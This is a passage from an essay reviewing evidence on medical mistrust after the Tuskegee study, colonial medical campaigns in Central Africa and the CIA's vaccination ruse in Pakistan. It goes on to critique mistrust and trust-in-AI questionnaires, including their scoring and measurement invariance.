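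The Associated Press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972. Alsan and Wanamaker reasoned that the news would matter most to older Black men living near Tuskegee, because they most resembled the victims. They measured how doctor visits and deaths changed after 1972 among Black men aged 45 to 74, then subtracted the change among white men in the same places. They checked whether the difference was larger closer to Tuskegee, and repeated the analysis with Black women in place of white men. The effect of a new clinic that helped everyone in a district would cancel out in both comparisons, and the effect of a change in how local hospitals treated all Black patients would cancel out in the second. A rival explanation must therefore involve something that began around 1972, harmed older Black men but not Black women or white men, and did more harm nearer to Tuskegee.

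The death rates of older Black and white men had been converging until the Tuskegee syphilis study was disclosed in 1972, after which they moved apart. For each standard deviation closer to Macon County (about 680 km), older Black men had 1.29 fewer contacts with doctors a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, a drop of 20–30% from their earlier level. Fewer of them entered hospital, but those who did stayed longer, which suggests that they arrived sicker. Their death rate from chronic diseases rose by about 5% relative to white men and 9% relative to Black women for each standard deviation of closeness, which was about 810 km in the mortality data. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, which they raised to 1.5 years in the 2018 version. The loss is about 35% of the 1980 gap in life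 expectancy between Black and white men.

Several details fit the explanation that the news caused the change. Black men near Tuskegee did not make fewer dental visits. Doctor visits fell more among poorer and less educated men, who had more in common with the victims, and among men who had never served in the armed forces and so had less experience of doctors. When Alsan and Wanamaker recalculated the effects as if the study had taken place elsewhere, the result was weaker for at least 92% of those locations.

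The evidence about mistrust is thinner. The national survey that Alsan and Wanamaker used had no question about trust in doctors until 1998. That year, each standard deviation of closeness to Tuskegee was associated with an increase in the probability that a Black man mistrusted doctors' judgement of 9 percentage points relative to white men and 12 relative to Black women. There is no equivalent measure for 1971, before the disclosure. The data on visits, deaths and attitudes also come from three separate sources, none of which follows the same person from hearing the news to avoiding doctors to dying early. If the design is sound, it identifies the effect of the disclosure on visits and deaths, but the role of mistrust in producing that effect is inferred from a correlation.

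Critics dispute whether the design is sound. In *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (The New York Times, 2016), Aaron Carroll found it hard to believe that Black men became afraid of doctors without sharing their fears with Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker argue that childbirth had given most women experience of doctors, and that people react most to harm done to others like them. They cite polls from before and after police beat Rodney King in 1991. The proportion who denied that police treated Black people fairly rose by 18% among Black men and 7% among Black women. The polls support their explanation only partly, because Black women did react to the beating, whereas Alsan and Wanamaker found no effect of the Tuskegee news on women.

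Carroll also objected that a circle around Macon County takes in almost exactly the Deep South, where Black men's health could have worsened for many reasons. When Alsan and Wanamaker looked only within the South, the effect on deaths remained, while the effect on doctor visits stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. Carroll's third objection was that doctors and hospitals may have turned Black men away or dismissed them, which would also produce fewer visits and more deaths. In The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health*, Bill Gardner concluded that something happened around 1972 in the American Southeast, which may or may not have been the disclosure.

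Kaestner (2024) went further in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*. After reanalysing the question, he concluded that Alsan and Wanamaker had relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that their article gives no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study's legacy raised Black men's mortality. He does think it plausible that the study created mistrust. The 1.5-year figure is therefore a contested estimate, and people who quote it as an established effect of Tuskegee are claiming too much.

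### Forced injections in Central Africa

Between 1921 and 1956, French military teams went from village to village in Cameroon and French Equatorial Africa to control sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by tsetse flies. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the teams forced people, often at gunpoint, to undergo examinations and injections. The teams gave people an early drug, atoxyl, whether or not they were known to be ill. It blinded up to 20% of patients, but the French kept using it into the 1930s because it was cheap and convenient. A later drug, Lomidine, didn't prevent the disease and caused gangrene and deaths. Officials thought it too dangerous for Europeans. In 1974 a French doctor who had taken part in the campaigns called the injections "pointless" and "dangerous".

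Lowes and Montero used thirty years of military records to work out how often the teams had visited each area, and compared this with modern health surveys in which interviewers offer people a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV. They treated refusal as a sign of mistrust in medicine. Overall, 4.8% of people refused. The refusal rate was 5.4 percentage points higher in areas the teams had visited in 15 of the thirty years than in areas they had never visited. Young children in the more-visited areas had also received a smaller share of nine standard vaccinations. The gap was 5.8 percentage points, and the average share was 53%.

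These are correlations, and the teams didn't choose their destinations at random. Lowes and Montero therefore looked for something that drew the teams to an area but didn't otherwise affect medical decisions today, and chose how well the soil suits cassava compared with millet. Women soaked cassava at the water's edge, where tsetse flies live, and cassava needs less cleared land, which leaves more bush for the flies, so the teams visited cassava-growing areas more often. Lowes and Montero then used only the variation in visits that the soil predicts. By this method, 15 years of visits raised refusals by 8.2 points and reduced vaccination by about 12.5 points.

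The result for refusals is stronger than the one for vaccination. The 95% confidence interval for vaccination runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 2, and the estimated fall is only about 4 points without adjustments for education and wealth.

The method fails if cassava soil affects health decisions in some other way. Cameroon allowed a test of this, because Britain governed part of the country and sent no such teams there. Within 50 km of the old border, the soil measure predicted more refusals and fewer vaccinations on the French side, but predicted neither on the British side. The difference between the two sides was statistically clearer for vaccinations than for refusals.

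People can refuse a blood test for reasons other than mistrust, such as fear of learning that they have HIV. But the pattern also held for the anaemia test alone, whose result is presumably less frightening. Poor access to care doesn't seem to explain it either. In Cameroon and Gabon, people in heavily visited areas were as likely as others to have a health centre nearby, but less likely to have had any contact with a public clinic or hospital in the past year.

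### Why it matters that the mistrust was confined to medicine

If the French teams went more often to places where people were already wary of outsiders, or where colonial rule was harsher in every respect, we would expect people there to be less trusting in general. Lowes and Montero checked this with surveys from Cameroon and Gabon, which asked people how much they trusted their neighbours, the police, the courts, the local government and others. Exposure to the campaigns made no measurable difference to their answers. In a wider sample, World Bank health projects got worse ratings in the more heavily visited areas, but the Bank's other projects did not.

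This suggests that people learned from the campaigns to distrust injections and the people who give them. A suspicious temperament or a backward culture would not by itself explain why the distrust is limited to medicine. If distrust is a response to a broken contract, it should be strongest where that contract applied, and here the contract was something like an understanding that medical workers would not force people to take a drug that might blind them.

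The surveys covered only two of the five countries and had no question about trust in medicine, so the contrast is between people's responses to the offer of a blood test and their stated views of the police and courts.

The mistrust also spread further than its cause. The interviewers who offer anaemia tests today don't work for the French army, and the test is a finger prick, not a dose of atoxyl. D'Cruz's idea that doubts about goodwill tend to spread seems half right here, because the mistrust spread from one medical institution to its successors over half a century but apparently not to the courts or the police. The mistrust may therefore be warranted as a response to colonial medicine but not to a modern clinic.

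Families seem to have passed the mistrust on. In Cameroon, the frequency of the teams' visits to a person's own ethnic group predicted refusals about twice as strongly as the frequency of their visits to the groups living around that person, although the difference could be due to chance. The Eton people of central Cameroon have a song about the injections, in which policemen beat a villager who is slow to fetch water.

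### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

In 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city as cover for obtaining DNA from the children in the compound. The health workers he hired didn't know about the plan. In July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden, *The Guardian* revealed the ruse. The Pakistani Taliban responded with propaganda that accused health workers of spying for the CIA and claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

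Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children old enough to have had their vaccinations before the news with those born later. They also compared districts by how many people had voted for Islamist parties, reasoning that parents in districts with more Islamist voters would hear more of the propaganda and find it more credible. After the news, vaccination rates fell by between 23% and 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th. They also found 0.8 more polio cases per district for each standard deviation of Islamist support, equivalent to doubling the average.

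Vaccination seems to have fallen because parents wanted it less, rather than because vaccinators stopped coming. Administrative records show that vaccination drives were no less intense in districts with more Islamist support. Parents there also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor and more likely to use informal ones, which suggests that the change in what they wanted extended beyond vaccines.

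The study can't separate the effect of the ruse from the effect of the propaganda. The Taliban had attacked vaccination since the early 2000s. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann argue that the ruse lent credibility to the Taliban's message. The fall in vaccination was larger for girls, which fits the rumour that the vaccine would sterilise them, and it was concentrated in districts where many people didn't follow or trust the mainstream media. Fear of Taliban violence might also have kept parents away, though Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann give some evidence against this. Because the study compares districts, any fall that was the same across the country would not show up in its figures.

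A Pakistani parent in 2012 may have held two beliefs about vaccination. One was that a vaccinator might be working for a foreign intelligence service, perhaps without knowing it. This belief was justified, because the CIA had just used vaccinators that way. The other was that the polio vaccine causes sterility, which is false, and the CIA's ruse was not evidence for it. A refusal of polio vaccine looks the same whichever belief lies behind it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann wrote in an article for the University of Warwick that groups that want to sow mistrust can magnify the effect of such an event. In this case, the story those groups could tell about the CIA was true.

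After the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested, the White House announced that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again. Parents in Pakistan had no way to check this promise, so their distrust could easily have continued even if the CIA kept its word.

### Past abuse and present treatment

All three studies trace mistrust to something an institution did in the past, an emphasis that many people who study or experience racism in American medicine find misleading. The historian Susan Reverby, an expert on the Tuskegee study, told Carroll that people often use "Tuskegee" as a metaphor for structural racism, and that the racism is the real issue. Another historian, Alice Dreger, told him that African Americans who distrust the health system see plenty of reasons around them and "don't have to look back 40 years".

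The complaint is partly about how hospitals respond to the historical explanation. If patients mistrust a hospital because of what the Public Health Service did in Tuskegee, Alabama, before 1972, the hospital is not at fault and need only reassure them. But it has to change how its doctors behave if the mistrust comes from a doctor ignoring a patient's pain last month. Constant references to Tuskegee can lead staff to assume the cause is historical without asking patients what happened to them recently.

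Alsan and Wanamaker answered that they had never blamed a single event alone. Gardner adds that long-standing racism could have had a larger effect even if their finding holds. Their design couldn't detect that effect because it measures only the change after one date and leaves out whatever was already there.

One of their results supports Dreger's view. Living near Tuskegee was linked to mistrusting doctors in 1998 among people who were at least ten years old at the time of the disclosure. Among those who were younger, the link was not statistically significant and generally ran in the opposite direction. So if young Black men mistrusted doctors in 1998, distance from Macon County doesn't help to explain why, but how they themselves had been treated might.

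*The lasting impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (2024) offers some evidence on the other side, linking Tuskegee to COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy among African Americans. According to the University of Georgia, Black residents of counties within 750 miles of Tuskegee were slower to get vaccinated than white residents of the same counties and than Black people in other regions. But that radius covers most of the South and a good deal beyond it, so Carroll's objection about geography applies even more strongly.

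Past and present harms are also harder to separate than the dispute implies. In April 1966, three-quarters of hospitals in the South still had separate wings for Black and white patients. A sixty-year-old Black man who read about Tuskegee in 1972 had probably known segregated hospitals for most of his life, so the news may have confirmed what he already suspected. *Increasing Representation of Black Primary Care Physicians*, a commentary on research into Black doctors and life expectancy, lists both clinician bias and medical experimentation among the causes of Black patients' distrust. More than half of the US counties in that research had no Black primary care physician.

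If present treatment affects mistrust, changing it should change what patients do, even if they still remember past harm. Lowes and Montero cite an experiment in Oakland, California, in which Alsan, Garrick and Graziani randomly assigned Black men to Black or white doctors. Men with a Black doctor were more likely to accept a flu vaccine and blood tests. Both groups shared the same history, so the difference must have come from the encounter with the doctor.

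The popular history of the Tuskegee syphilis study is simplified. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, notes that Black-run institutions, including the Tuskegee Institute, helped coordinate the study, and that published tables list some participants who did receive treatment, including penicillin. Neither fact excuses the study. But people respond to the account they have heard, so their mistrust may be a good guide to how an institution generally behaves even if that account is not an accurate record of what it did.

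Mistrust also can't account for all of the difference in health. At age 45, white men in 1980 could expect to live about 3.9 years longer than Black men. By Alsan and Wanamaker's working estimate, removing the whole effect of the disclosure would leave a gap of about 2.5 years. Mistrust from other sources may explain some of the remaining gap, but so may poverty, lack of insurance and worse care.

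For at least one disease, survival seems to depend heavily on care. *They don't care to study it*, a study of patients with multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) and their carers, cites research showing that Black patients survive longer than white patients when they receive equitable care. The same is true among participants in American clinical trials. People who join a trial may be more trusting than most, so the trial results alone don't show that equal treatment would be enough for everyone. But they make it hard to attribute the usual gap in survival to biology.

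### The critique of deficit framing

Medical researchers often measure mistrust to predict who will refuse treatment, which easily leads them to treat mistrust as a deficit in patients. Alsan and Wanamaker describe a 2016 study of Black men with HIV and poor adherence to treatment, in which 63% held what the researchers called a "conspiracy belief", for example that the federal government had introduced HIV into the Black population. There is no good evidence for that belief. But the label leaves out that a federal agency had deceived Black men about a sexually transmitted disease for forty years, which makes the suspicion much less strange than it sounds.

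Even researchers who document the harm can frame mistrust this way. Alsan and Wanamaker conclude that understanding the history behind people's beliefs, "even if currently maladaptive", could help policymakers increase demand for health care. Lowes and Montero write that building demand may require rebuilding trust. Neither remark is unreasonable, since the care often saves lives. But both treat low demand as the problem, and a reader could conclude that the remedy is better persuasion.

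Critics of deficit framing object that it tries to change patients when institutions are what need to change. If a clinic gives Black patients less pain relief, a leaflet about the clinic's values leaves the pain untreated and may persuade some patients to put up with it. Benjamin made a version of this objection in commenting on the cost-predicting algorithm, saying that the issue was the industry's lack of trustworthiness. Gardner made another, observing that most health care providers assume people trust them and that their institutions make little effort to understand the communities they serve. Providers who start from that assumption would look for an explanation only when a patient mistrusts them.

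Some researchers now describe medical mistrust as justified. *Exploring Health Priorities in the Barbershop*, a study of what barbers and their clients think matters for Black men's health, lists "justified medical mistrust" with anti-Black racism among the barriers that Black men face. This improves on deficit framing by putting the cause outside the patient. But calling a whole group's mistrust justified in advance shares a weakness with deficit framing, because in both cases researchers judge the mistrust without asking what each person distrusts or on what evidence. The Pakistani parent who feared spies and the one who feared sterilisation would both count as mistrustful, but only the first had good grounds.

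### When reasonable mistrust is costly

Defenders of efforts to reduce mistrust can accept nearly all of this criticism and still argue that mistrust hurts the people who feel it. A patient can have good reason to mistrust doctors in general, be wrong about the doctor in front of her, and become sicker as a result.

A patient may know from experience and from her neighbours that about 30% of local doctors dismiss people like her, but not which ones. Her wariness is justified, but if she assumes every doctor will dismiss her, she will be wrong seven times out of ten. Whether she should still stay away depends on the possible harms and benefits. If a dismissive doctor would only waste her afternoon and a good one could catch a cancer early, she should go. If a dismissive doctor might report her to the police or operate without her consent, avoiding all doctors could be the safer choice.

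Alsan and Wanamaker model the response to Tuskegee in much this way. In their model, people hold beliefs about how many doctors are trustworthy and revise them when news arrives. Those who most resemble the victims treat the news as stronger evidence of how doctors will treat them. The people who revise their beliefs most see doctors less, even though everyone in the model is rational. Someone with a broken leg will go to hospital whether or not they trust it, so the harm is greatest for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and cancer, where a person may feel well for years while the disease advances.

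The model also shows why the mistake can be hard to correct. Military service had given some Black men regular contact with doctors before 1972, and they reacted less to the news. Those with little such experience reacted more and then avoided the visits that might have reassured them. More contact only reassures patients if doctors treat them well. If the doctors are dismissive, each visit gives patients more evidence against them.

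Mistrust can also harm people who do not share it. The children in Pakistan and Central Africa who missed their vaccinations did not themselves mistrust the CIA or the French army, and some of the extra polio cases may have been in families that trusted vaccines but lived among neighbours who had refused them. In 2016, *The New York Times* linked a severe tuberculosis outbreak in Marion, Alabama, to mistrust that it traced partly to the Tuskegee study.

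Patients who are harmed by their mistrust of doctors aren't necessarily to blame. If the Tuskegee study led a man to avoid doctors and he died of a treatable heart condition, his death is part of the harm the study did, even though he was never in it, because the Public Health Service had made his caution reasonable.

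## What trust and mistrust questionnaires measure

Health researchers use medical mistrust questionnaires to compare communities and predict who will decline care. AI researchers use similar questionnaires to measure trust in AI. A score doesn't show whether the respondent has good grounds for suspicion, and on some questions a respondent who answers from accurate knowledge scores as mistrustful.

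### Two scales for medical mistrust

The Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale is about how healthcare workers treat the respondent's own ethnic group. Its developers wanted to study breast cancer screening and treatment among Black and Latina women, according to *Measuring research mistrust in adolescents and adults* (Knopf, Krombach and colleagues, 2021). Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four statements are favourable to healthcare workers, so researchers reverse those scores, turning a 5 into a 1. Totals run from 12 to 60, and higher totals mean more mistrust. Six statements form a suspicion subscale, three cover disparities in care between groups, and three cover lack of support from healthcare workers.

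The Medical Mistrust Index measures mistrust of healthcare organisations in general. The full version has 17 items and the short form has seven. Researchers score it in different ways. Anderson and Cintron (2025), in *Pilot evaluation of the Health Organization and System Trustworthiness scale*, average the seven answers on a scale from 1 to 4. *Web-Based Health Information–Seeking Methods and Time Since Provider Engagement* adds up answers coded from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 28. Comparing mistrust between two such studies requires converting the scores, and even then the answer options differ.

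Researchers usually check reliability with Cronbach's alpha, a number that approaches 1 when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 0.7. Five items from the Index reached 0.77 in Black communities in Miami, according to *A latent class analyses of economic stability, medical mistrust, and barriers*. Results for the Group-Based scale vary more:

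- *Medical Mistrust, COVID-19 Stress, and Intent to Vaccinate in Racial–Ethnic Minorities* reports an alpha of 0.86 overall and 0.81 among Black respondents.
- Peter, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Black parents’ views and understanding of prenatal genetic testing*, found 0.83 among 110 Black parents in the UK, but only 0.49 for the lack-of-support subscale.
- Pederson, Azman and colleagues (2025), in *The potential mediating role of depression on medical mistrust*, found only 0.62 among 1,042 Black adults in the United States.

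Researchers also disagree about whether the scale has three parts. Coker, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Black Women’s Lived Experiences of Medical Mistrust and Trust*, found that the three subscales fitted the answers of 255 Black women in Florida well. Pederson and colleagues instead found two groups of items, eight that express mistrust and four that express trust. Some people tend to agree with any statement they read. This would raise both scores and, once researchers reverse the trust items, lower the alpha of the total.

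That habit might also explain an odd result in the same survey. The least mistrustful quarter of respondents were the least willing to see a mental health professional about an emotional problem. Compared with that group, willingness was 50% higher in the third quarter and 23% higher in the most mistrustful quarter, so a high mistrust score did not identify the people least willing to seek this help.

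### When accurate knowledge counts as mistrust

Some statements on these scales express an attitude, such as "You'd better be cautious when dealing with healthcare organizations". Others are claims about what happens in hospitals, which someone could in principle check against records. A few are about motives, which are harder to check.

| Kind of statement | Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale | Medical Mistrust Index (short form) |
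|---|---|---|
| Attitude | My group should be suspicious of medical information; should be suspicious of modern medicine; should not confide in staff; cannot trust them | Be cautious with healthcare organisations; I sometimes wonder if they know what they are doing |
| Factual claim | Staff hide information from my group; don't take our complaints seriously; give us the same care as others (three versions, all reversed); have treated me unfairly | They have sometimes misled patients; usually cover up mistakes; don't always keep information private; often make mistakes |
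| Motive | Staff have my group's best interests in mind (reversed); treat us like guinea pigs | They care more about money than about patients |

People who have heard of the Tuskegee study have good reason to agree that healthcare organisations have sometimes misled patients, whatever they think of their own doctors, but agreeing raises their mistrust scores. The statement "Mistakes are common" is vaguer, but Anderson and Cintron cite an estimate that about 1 in 20 patients suffers preventable harm. They add that Black patients had more safety incidents than white patients of the same age and gender in the same hospitals.

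The disparities subscale consists entirely of statements that the respondent's group gets the same care as others. In the UK survey by Peter and colleagues, only 7.3% of parents agreed with one of these statements. The rest were probably right not to agree. Peter and colleagues cite evidence that Black women in the UK are three times as likely as white women to die during pregnancy or shortly afterwards. Poverty and earlier illness could account for part of that difference, but Peter and colleagues also cite evidence that Black women receive fewer antenatal checks and scans, which is a difference in care itself.

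The parents' average total was 38.2, which Peter and colleagues describe as moderate to high mistrust. But the published item averages show that the parents averaged only 2.6 on the four attitude statements, so on the whole they disagreed that Black people should be suspicious of medicine or keep things from staff. They averaged 3.6 on the six factual statements. If they had also averaged 2.6 on these, their total would have been about 32, well below the scale's midpoint of 36. Much of what the survey measured as mistrust was therefore a belief that Black patients get worse care.

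Cut-off points can make this worse. Al-Hasan, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health*, surveyed 833 people with liver cancer in Texas and Florida and counted an average above 3 as high mistrust. Suppose a Black patient chooses the midpoint for 11 statements and disagrees, correctly, that hospitals give every ethnic group the same kind of care. That answer is reversed to a 4, so her average is 37 ÷ 12, or 3.08, and one true belief has put her in the high-mistrust group. A white patient who gave the same answers because he knows his group gets better care would also be counted as highly mistrustful.

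In that survey, 14.2% of Black patients and 0.7% of white patients had high mistrust. The size of such a gap depends partly on the scale. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Medical Mistrust*, cancer patients in Philadelphia completed both questionnaires. On the Index, 31.8% of African American patients had an "unsure" or high score, about twice the 14.3% of white patients who did. On the Group-Based scale, 37.8% of African American patients had moderate mistrust, more than four times the 8.5% of white patients who did. The different cut-offs may explain some of the difference between the scales, but a scale about how one's own ethnic group is treated will also tend to produce different scores for groups that hospitals treat differently.

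People who use these scales can fairly defend them as predictors of who will decline care. That purpose doesn't require separating mistaken mistrust from justified mistrust, since a patient who correctly expects bad treatment may stay away just as a misinformed one does. Higher scores in the UK survey went with less favourable attitudes to prenatal screening, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). But a hospital that wants to respond to a high score still has to find out whether the patient is misinformed or correctly expects bad treatment.

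Knopf and colleagues came close to testing whether the factual statements measure something separate when they adapted six items to medical research and gave them to 365 adults and 250 adolescents. Five items, about suspicion, hidden information and treating people like guinea pigs, were closely correlated with each other, but the sixth, which says that researchers treat all racial and ethnic groups the same, was not closely correlated with them. Dropping it raised alpha from 0.853 to 0.912 among adults, and Knopf and colleagues recommend the five-item version.

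They suspect that the reversed wording confused people. Another possible explanation is that someone can believe researchers treat groups unequally without being generally suspicious of them. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, because the only statement about equal treatment was also the only reversed one. The statement about hidden information is also factual, and it fitted well with the suspicious items, so people's answers don't separate cleanly into facts and attitudes. Removing the statement about equal treatment made the scale more consistent, but it was the only statement that a research institution could have compared with its own conduct.

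Coker and colleagues also found a hint that knowledge affects the score. Women with graduate or professional degrees scored 1.7 points higher on the three disparities items and 2 points higher on the six suspicion items, so the difference per item was larger for disparities. This would be expected if these women knew more about unequal care, though education might raise suspicion in other ways.

### Perceived trustworthiness

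Anderson and Cintron developed the Health Organization and System Trustworthiness (HOST) scale to ask people about the institution's qualities rather than their own suspicion. Respondents say how far they agree, from "completely" to "not at all", that healthcare institutions:

1. provide the highest quality of care;
2. put the respondent's medical needs above everything else, including costs;
3. will be held accountable if they harm the respondent;
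4. treat all patients the same regardless of race or ethnicity;
5. care only about keeping costs down and not about what the respondent needs.

Anderson and Cintron tested the scale on 4,100 adults in the United States in July 2021. The sample was not random, but quotas made about a quarter of it Black and a quarter Hispanic. Answers to the statement about keeping costs down did not fit the pattern of answers to the others, so their later tests of the scale's structure use only the other four items. They think the statement failed because it combines two claims. The direction of its wording may also be the reason, since it was the only unfavourable statement on the list. The same may be true of the item that Knopf and colleagues dropped, which was the only favourable one on their list.

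HOST scores correlated at 0.52 with the Medical Mistrust Index, so each accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. The two predicted equally well whether someone had received a COVID-19 vaccine. HOST scores correlated much more strongly with people's ratings of the drug companies, regulators, doctors and officials behind the vaccines (0.71, against 0.14 for the Index). Part of that difference may be artificial, because those ratings used the same response options as HOST, from "completely" to "not at all".

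Despite its name, the HOST scale measures perceptions of trustworthiness. Anderson and Cintron call it "a perception-based measure" and say that assessing trustworthiness itself would take evidence such as safety indicators, error rates and how well an institution enforces its policies. An advertising campaign could raise a hospital's HOST score without improving how the hospital treats anyone. The statement about treating all patients the same is again a factual claim, and the percentage of people who agree with it is not evidence that it is true.

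### Comparing scores between groups

Even as a measure of perceptions, a scale allows a fair comparison between two communities only if it works the same way in both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. To test it, they usually treat each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = starting point + (strength × underlying trust) + random error

The starting point is how people with an average level of trust tend to answer that item. The strength is how much their answer changes when their trust rises by one unit. Researchers then test for three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

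- **Configural invariance:** the same items belong together in every group.
- **Metric invariance:** each item also has the same strength in every group, so an equal rise in trust changes the answers equally.
- **Scalar invariance:** each item also has the same starting point, so people with equal trust give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.

Comparing groups' average scores requires scalar invariance. Without it, a difference in scores may come from the questions rather than from trust.

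Suppose two women have the same underlying trust in a hospital, and a survey asks each to rate five favourable statements on a sliding scale from 1 to 5. One gives every statement a 4. The other has watched staff ignore her relatives' pain, so she gives "this hospital treats all patients the same" a 2.5 and the rest a 4. Their averages are 4.0 and 3.7, so the survey shows a trust gap of 0.3 points, although the women differ only in what they have seen.

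If the same thing happens throughout two communities, surveying more people will only measure the false gap more precisely. A gap of 0.3 is not trivial. In the Philadelphia study, the Group-Based scale ran from 1 to 5 and had a standard deviation of 0.79, so that gap would be more than a third of a standard deviation.

A test of scalar invariance can detect this problem because one item is out of line with the other four. But if the second woman's experience had lowered all five answers equally, the test could not have distinguished this effect from lower trust.

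In practice, researchers fit a statistical model to the answers, force the strengths and then the starting points to be equal across groups, and see how much worse the model fits. Anderson and Cintron treated a drop of up to 0.01 in a standard index of fit as acceptable. Their results for the four remaining HOST items were:

| Groups compared | Drop when strengths are equal | Further drop when starting points are equal |
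|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| LGBTQ status | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Regular source of care or none | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.001 | 0.016 |

Anderson and Cintron conclude that scalar invariance held for gender, LGBTQ status and access to regular care, but that only metric invariance held across racial groups. Strictly, the gender result also exceeds their limit. They note that some methodologists accept a drop of up to 0.02 when comparing many groups, and by that standard scalar invariance would also hold across racial groups. So there is some evidence against comparing racial groups on this scale, but it is not overwhelming.

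The overall test doesn't identify which item caused the problem, though the statement about equal treatment regardless of race is an obvious candidate. Anderson and Cintron suggest that some communities judge institutions more by how they treat the whole group than by individual experience. Many researchers never test for invariance. For example, Al-Hasan and colleagues compared Black, Hispanic and white patients on the Group-Based scale, but their methods include no such test.

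### The same faults in questionnaires about AI

After reviewing 95 articles, Shukla, Schilt-Solberg and Gibson-Scipio (2025), in *Medical Mistrust*, concluded that mistrust is more than low trust, but AI researchers often combine trust and distrust in one score. The Trust between People and Automation scale, which Scharowski and colleagues tested, has seven trust items and five distrust items, and researchers commonly reverse the distrust items and average all 12. Suppose a patient who has never heard of a hospital's triage tool answers 4 out of 7 to every item and averages 4. Another patient thinks the tool works well but suspects the hospital's intentions, so she answers 6 to every item. Reversing turns her distrust answers into 2s, and her average is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) ÷ 12, or 4.3. The two scores are nearly the same, although the second patient has a specific complaint and the first has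 no opinion.

Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately, but *Humans vs. Robots* (2026) still reversed items from this questionnaire. Other scales leave distrust out, such as the 11-item scale in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which covers benevolence, integrity and competence. Ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so respondents hardly distinguished whether the AI meant well from whether it was honest. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a better scale, developed with surveys in China and the United States. It has a separate score for perceived risk, with items on whether the AI is deceptive or underhanded.

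Shortening a trust scale can accidentally remove the items that measure distrust. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* describes how researchers reduced the 12-item questionnaire to three items, favouring those that correlated most strongly with the total score. This is a sensible way to make a short scale consistent, but it tends to exclude items that measure something distinct, such as suspicion of the operator.

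Scores on these questionnaires change with how well an AI system performs, at least when people can see it. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, the bad chatbot made errors such as saying that the sky is brown. Average trust was 4.6 out of 7 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one, while average distrust was 2.3 and 4.8. Few patients could spot a triage tool's errors as easily. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review, reports that scores on the three-item version also change with trustworthiness, but warns that a high or low score alone can't establish good judgement.

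Many questionnaires also don't specify what the respondent is supposed to trust. One item in a survey of nurses, *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, is "I would rely on AI without hesitation". A nurse who trusts software that checks drug doses but distrusts a chatbot cannot express both views in one answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people rated "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools" for health information, and the researchers averaged all 11 answers into one score. The scale by Sun and colleagues includes a statement that one could confide in AI and know that it would not discuss one's concerns with others. Whether anyone else reads those conversations depends largely on the company that runs the system, but the item is worded as if the software decides.

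Respondents may miss such distinctions unless the wording makes them clear. In pilot tests for *Humans vs. Robots*, some participants thought "the system" meant the stage on which the researchers had filmed their demonstration. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. Participants struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or accuracy.

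Some newer instruments are more specific. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale that covers only health advice from AI. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists a chatbot scale with a separate dimension for the credibility of institutions. The questions in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* ask whether people trust their own healthcare system to use AI responsibly and to make sure that an AI tool does not harm them. A hospital could act on the answers because they are about its own conduct.

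Developers of AI scales have done some work on invariance, which means that a scale works the same way across groups, but little of it concerns harmed communities. Sun and colleagues found that their scale worked the same way for men and women. Between China and the United States, the items were equally strongly related to what the scale measures, but people with the same underlying level answered some items differently on average, so comparing even these two countries requires a statistical correction. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) compares 1,343 users by gender, age, education, socioeconomic status and region. Scharowski and colleagues recorded their participants' age, gender and country. None of these three studies tested invariance across racial groups.

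*Development and Validation of the Perceptions of Research Trustworthiness Scale* describes a questionnaire about medical research for minoritised racial and ethnic groups. The questionnaire has nine trust items and nine distrust items, scored separately, and 44% of the 532 people in the validation study were Black or Latino. Researchers could start from it to develop a similar questionnaire about AI. Until someone develops and validates one, a lower average among Black respondents on a trust-in-AI scale could mean that they trust AI less, that they know more about how institutions have used it, or that they have a different institution in mind when they read the word "AI".

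## Trust in AI among communities with histories of institutional harm

People who have faced discrimination in health care are less likely to trust their health system to use AI well, and there is little evidence that knowing more about AI affects this trust. The best evidence comes from *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a nationally representative survey of 2,039 US adults conducted in mid-2023. If only answers of "fairly true" and "very true" count as trust, 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly and 57.7% had low trust in it to protect them from harm by an AI tool.

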